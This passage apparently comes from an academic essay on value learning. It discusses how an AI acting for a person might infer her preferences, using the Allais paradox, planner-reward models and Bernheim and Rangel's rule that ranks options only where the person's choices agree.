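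The Allais paradox shows that logic won't supply the answer either. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They would also rather have a 10% chance of $2,500,000 than an 11% chance of $500,000. If $u$ is the value of a prize, and winning nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies

$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$$

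and the second implies the opposite. According to expected utility theory, at least one of the choices must change, but the theory gives no preference between changing the first and changing the second.

The planner-reward pair has the structure that Infante and colleagues object to, in which a reward function contains the true desires and a planner distorts them. But they don't reject every such model. Some energy companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks of them. The ticket buyer's estimate of the odds can be mistaken in a similar way, since there is a correct answer, but her daydream is more like the mug example, where there is no correct answer to compare it with.

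Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the practice by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly about whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that the structural idea makes sense of a purified preference without assuming an agent inside her who reasons perfectly. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't give us a price for the mug, because any one of $3.12, $7.12 and $5 would be consistent if she stuck to it.

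If people often have no inner quantity that matches the desire in a human model, adding steps to the model can improve its predictions without helping to identify the desire. Designers would do better to vary the circumstances of a choice than to add another bias to the planner, because they would at least see where the person has no settled preference.

### Ranking only where choices agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for someone without modelling her mind. Under their rule, one option is better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking.

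Suppose one student behaves like both groups in the mug experiment. Whether or not she owns the mug, she takes $8 over it and takes it over $3, so an AI acting for her can safely do the same. At $5, she keeps the mug if she owns it and takes the money if she doesn't. The AI has no basis for deciding at that price, and it would be wrong to invent one.

The rule is too cautious to help with the ticket buyer. She buys on 60% of days and declines on the rest, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst leave out choices made by someone who misunderstood what was on offer, which would remove the days before the lesson. But she still buys on 27% of the days after it, so the rule still gives no ranking. A Boltzmann model treats the minority of her choices as noise, whereas under this rule a single slip prevents a ranking. For two options she has already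 faced, more data can remove a ranking but never create one, so the AI grows less confident as it watches her. This at least avoids the false precision of the model at the start.

The rule needs no steps between desire and act, apart from some account of belief to decide which choices to leave out. Applying it requires choices made under as many different conditions as possible. But it can't detect a mistake that someone always makes. If we treat wearing a seat belt on a short trip as a different option from wearing it on a long one, the rule counts the man's bad habit as a preference. If we treat them as the same option under different conditions, his choices conflict and the rule gives no answer. His behaviour doesn't show which description is right, so somebody has to decide that before the ranking begins.
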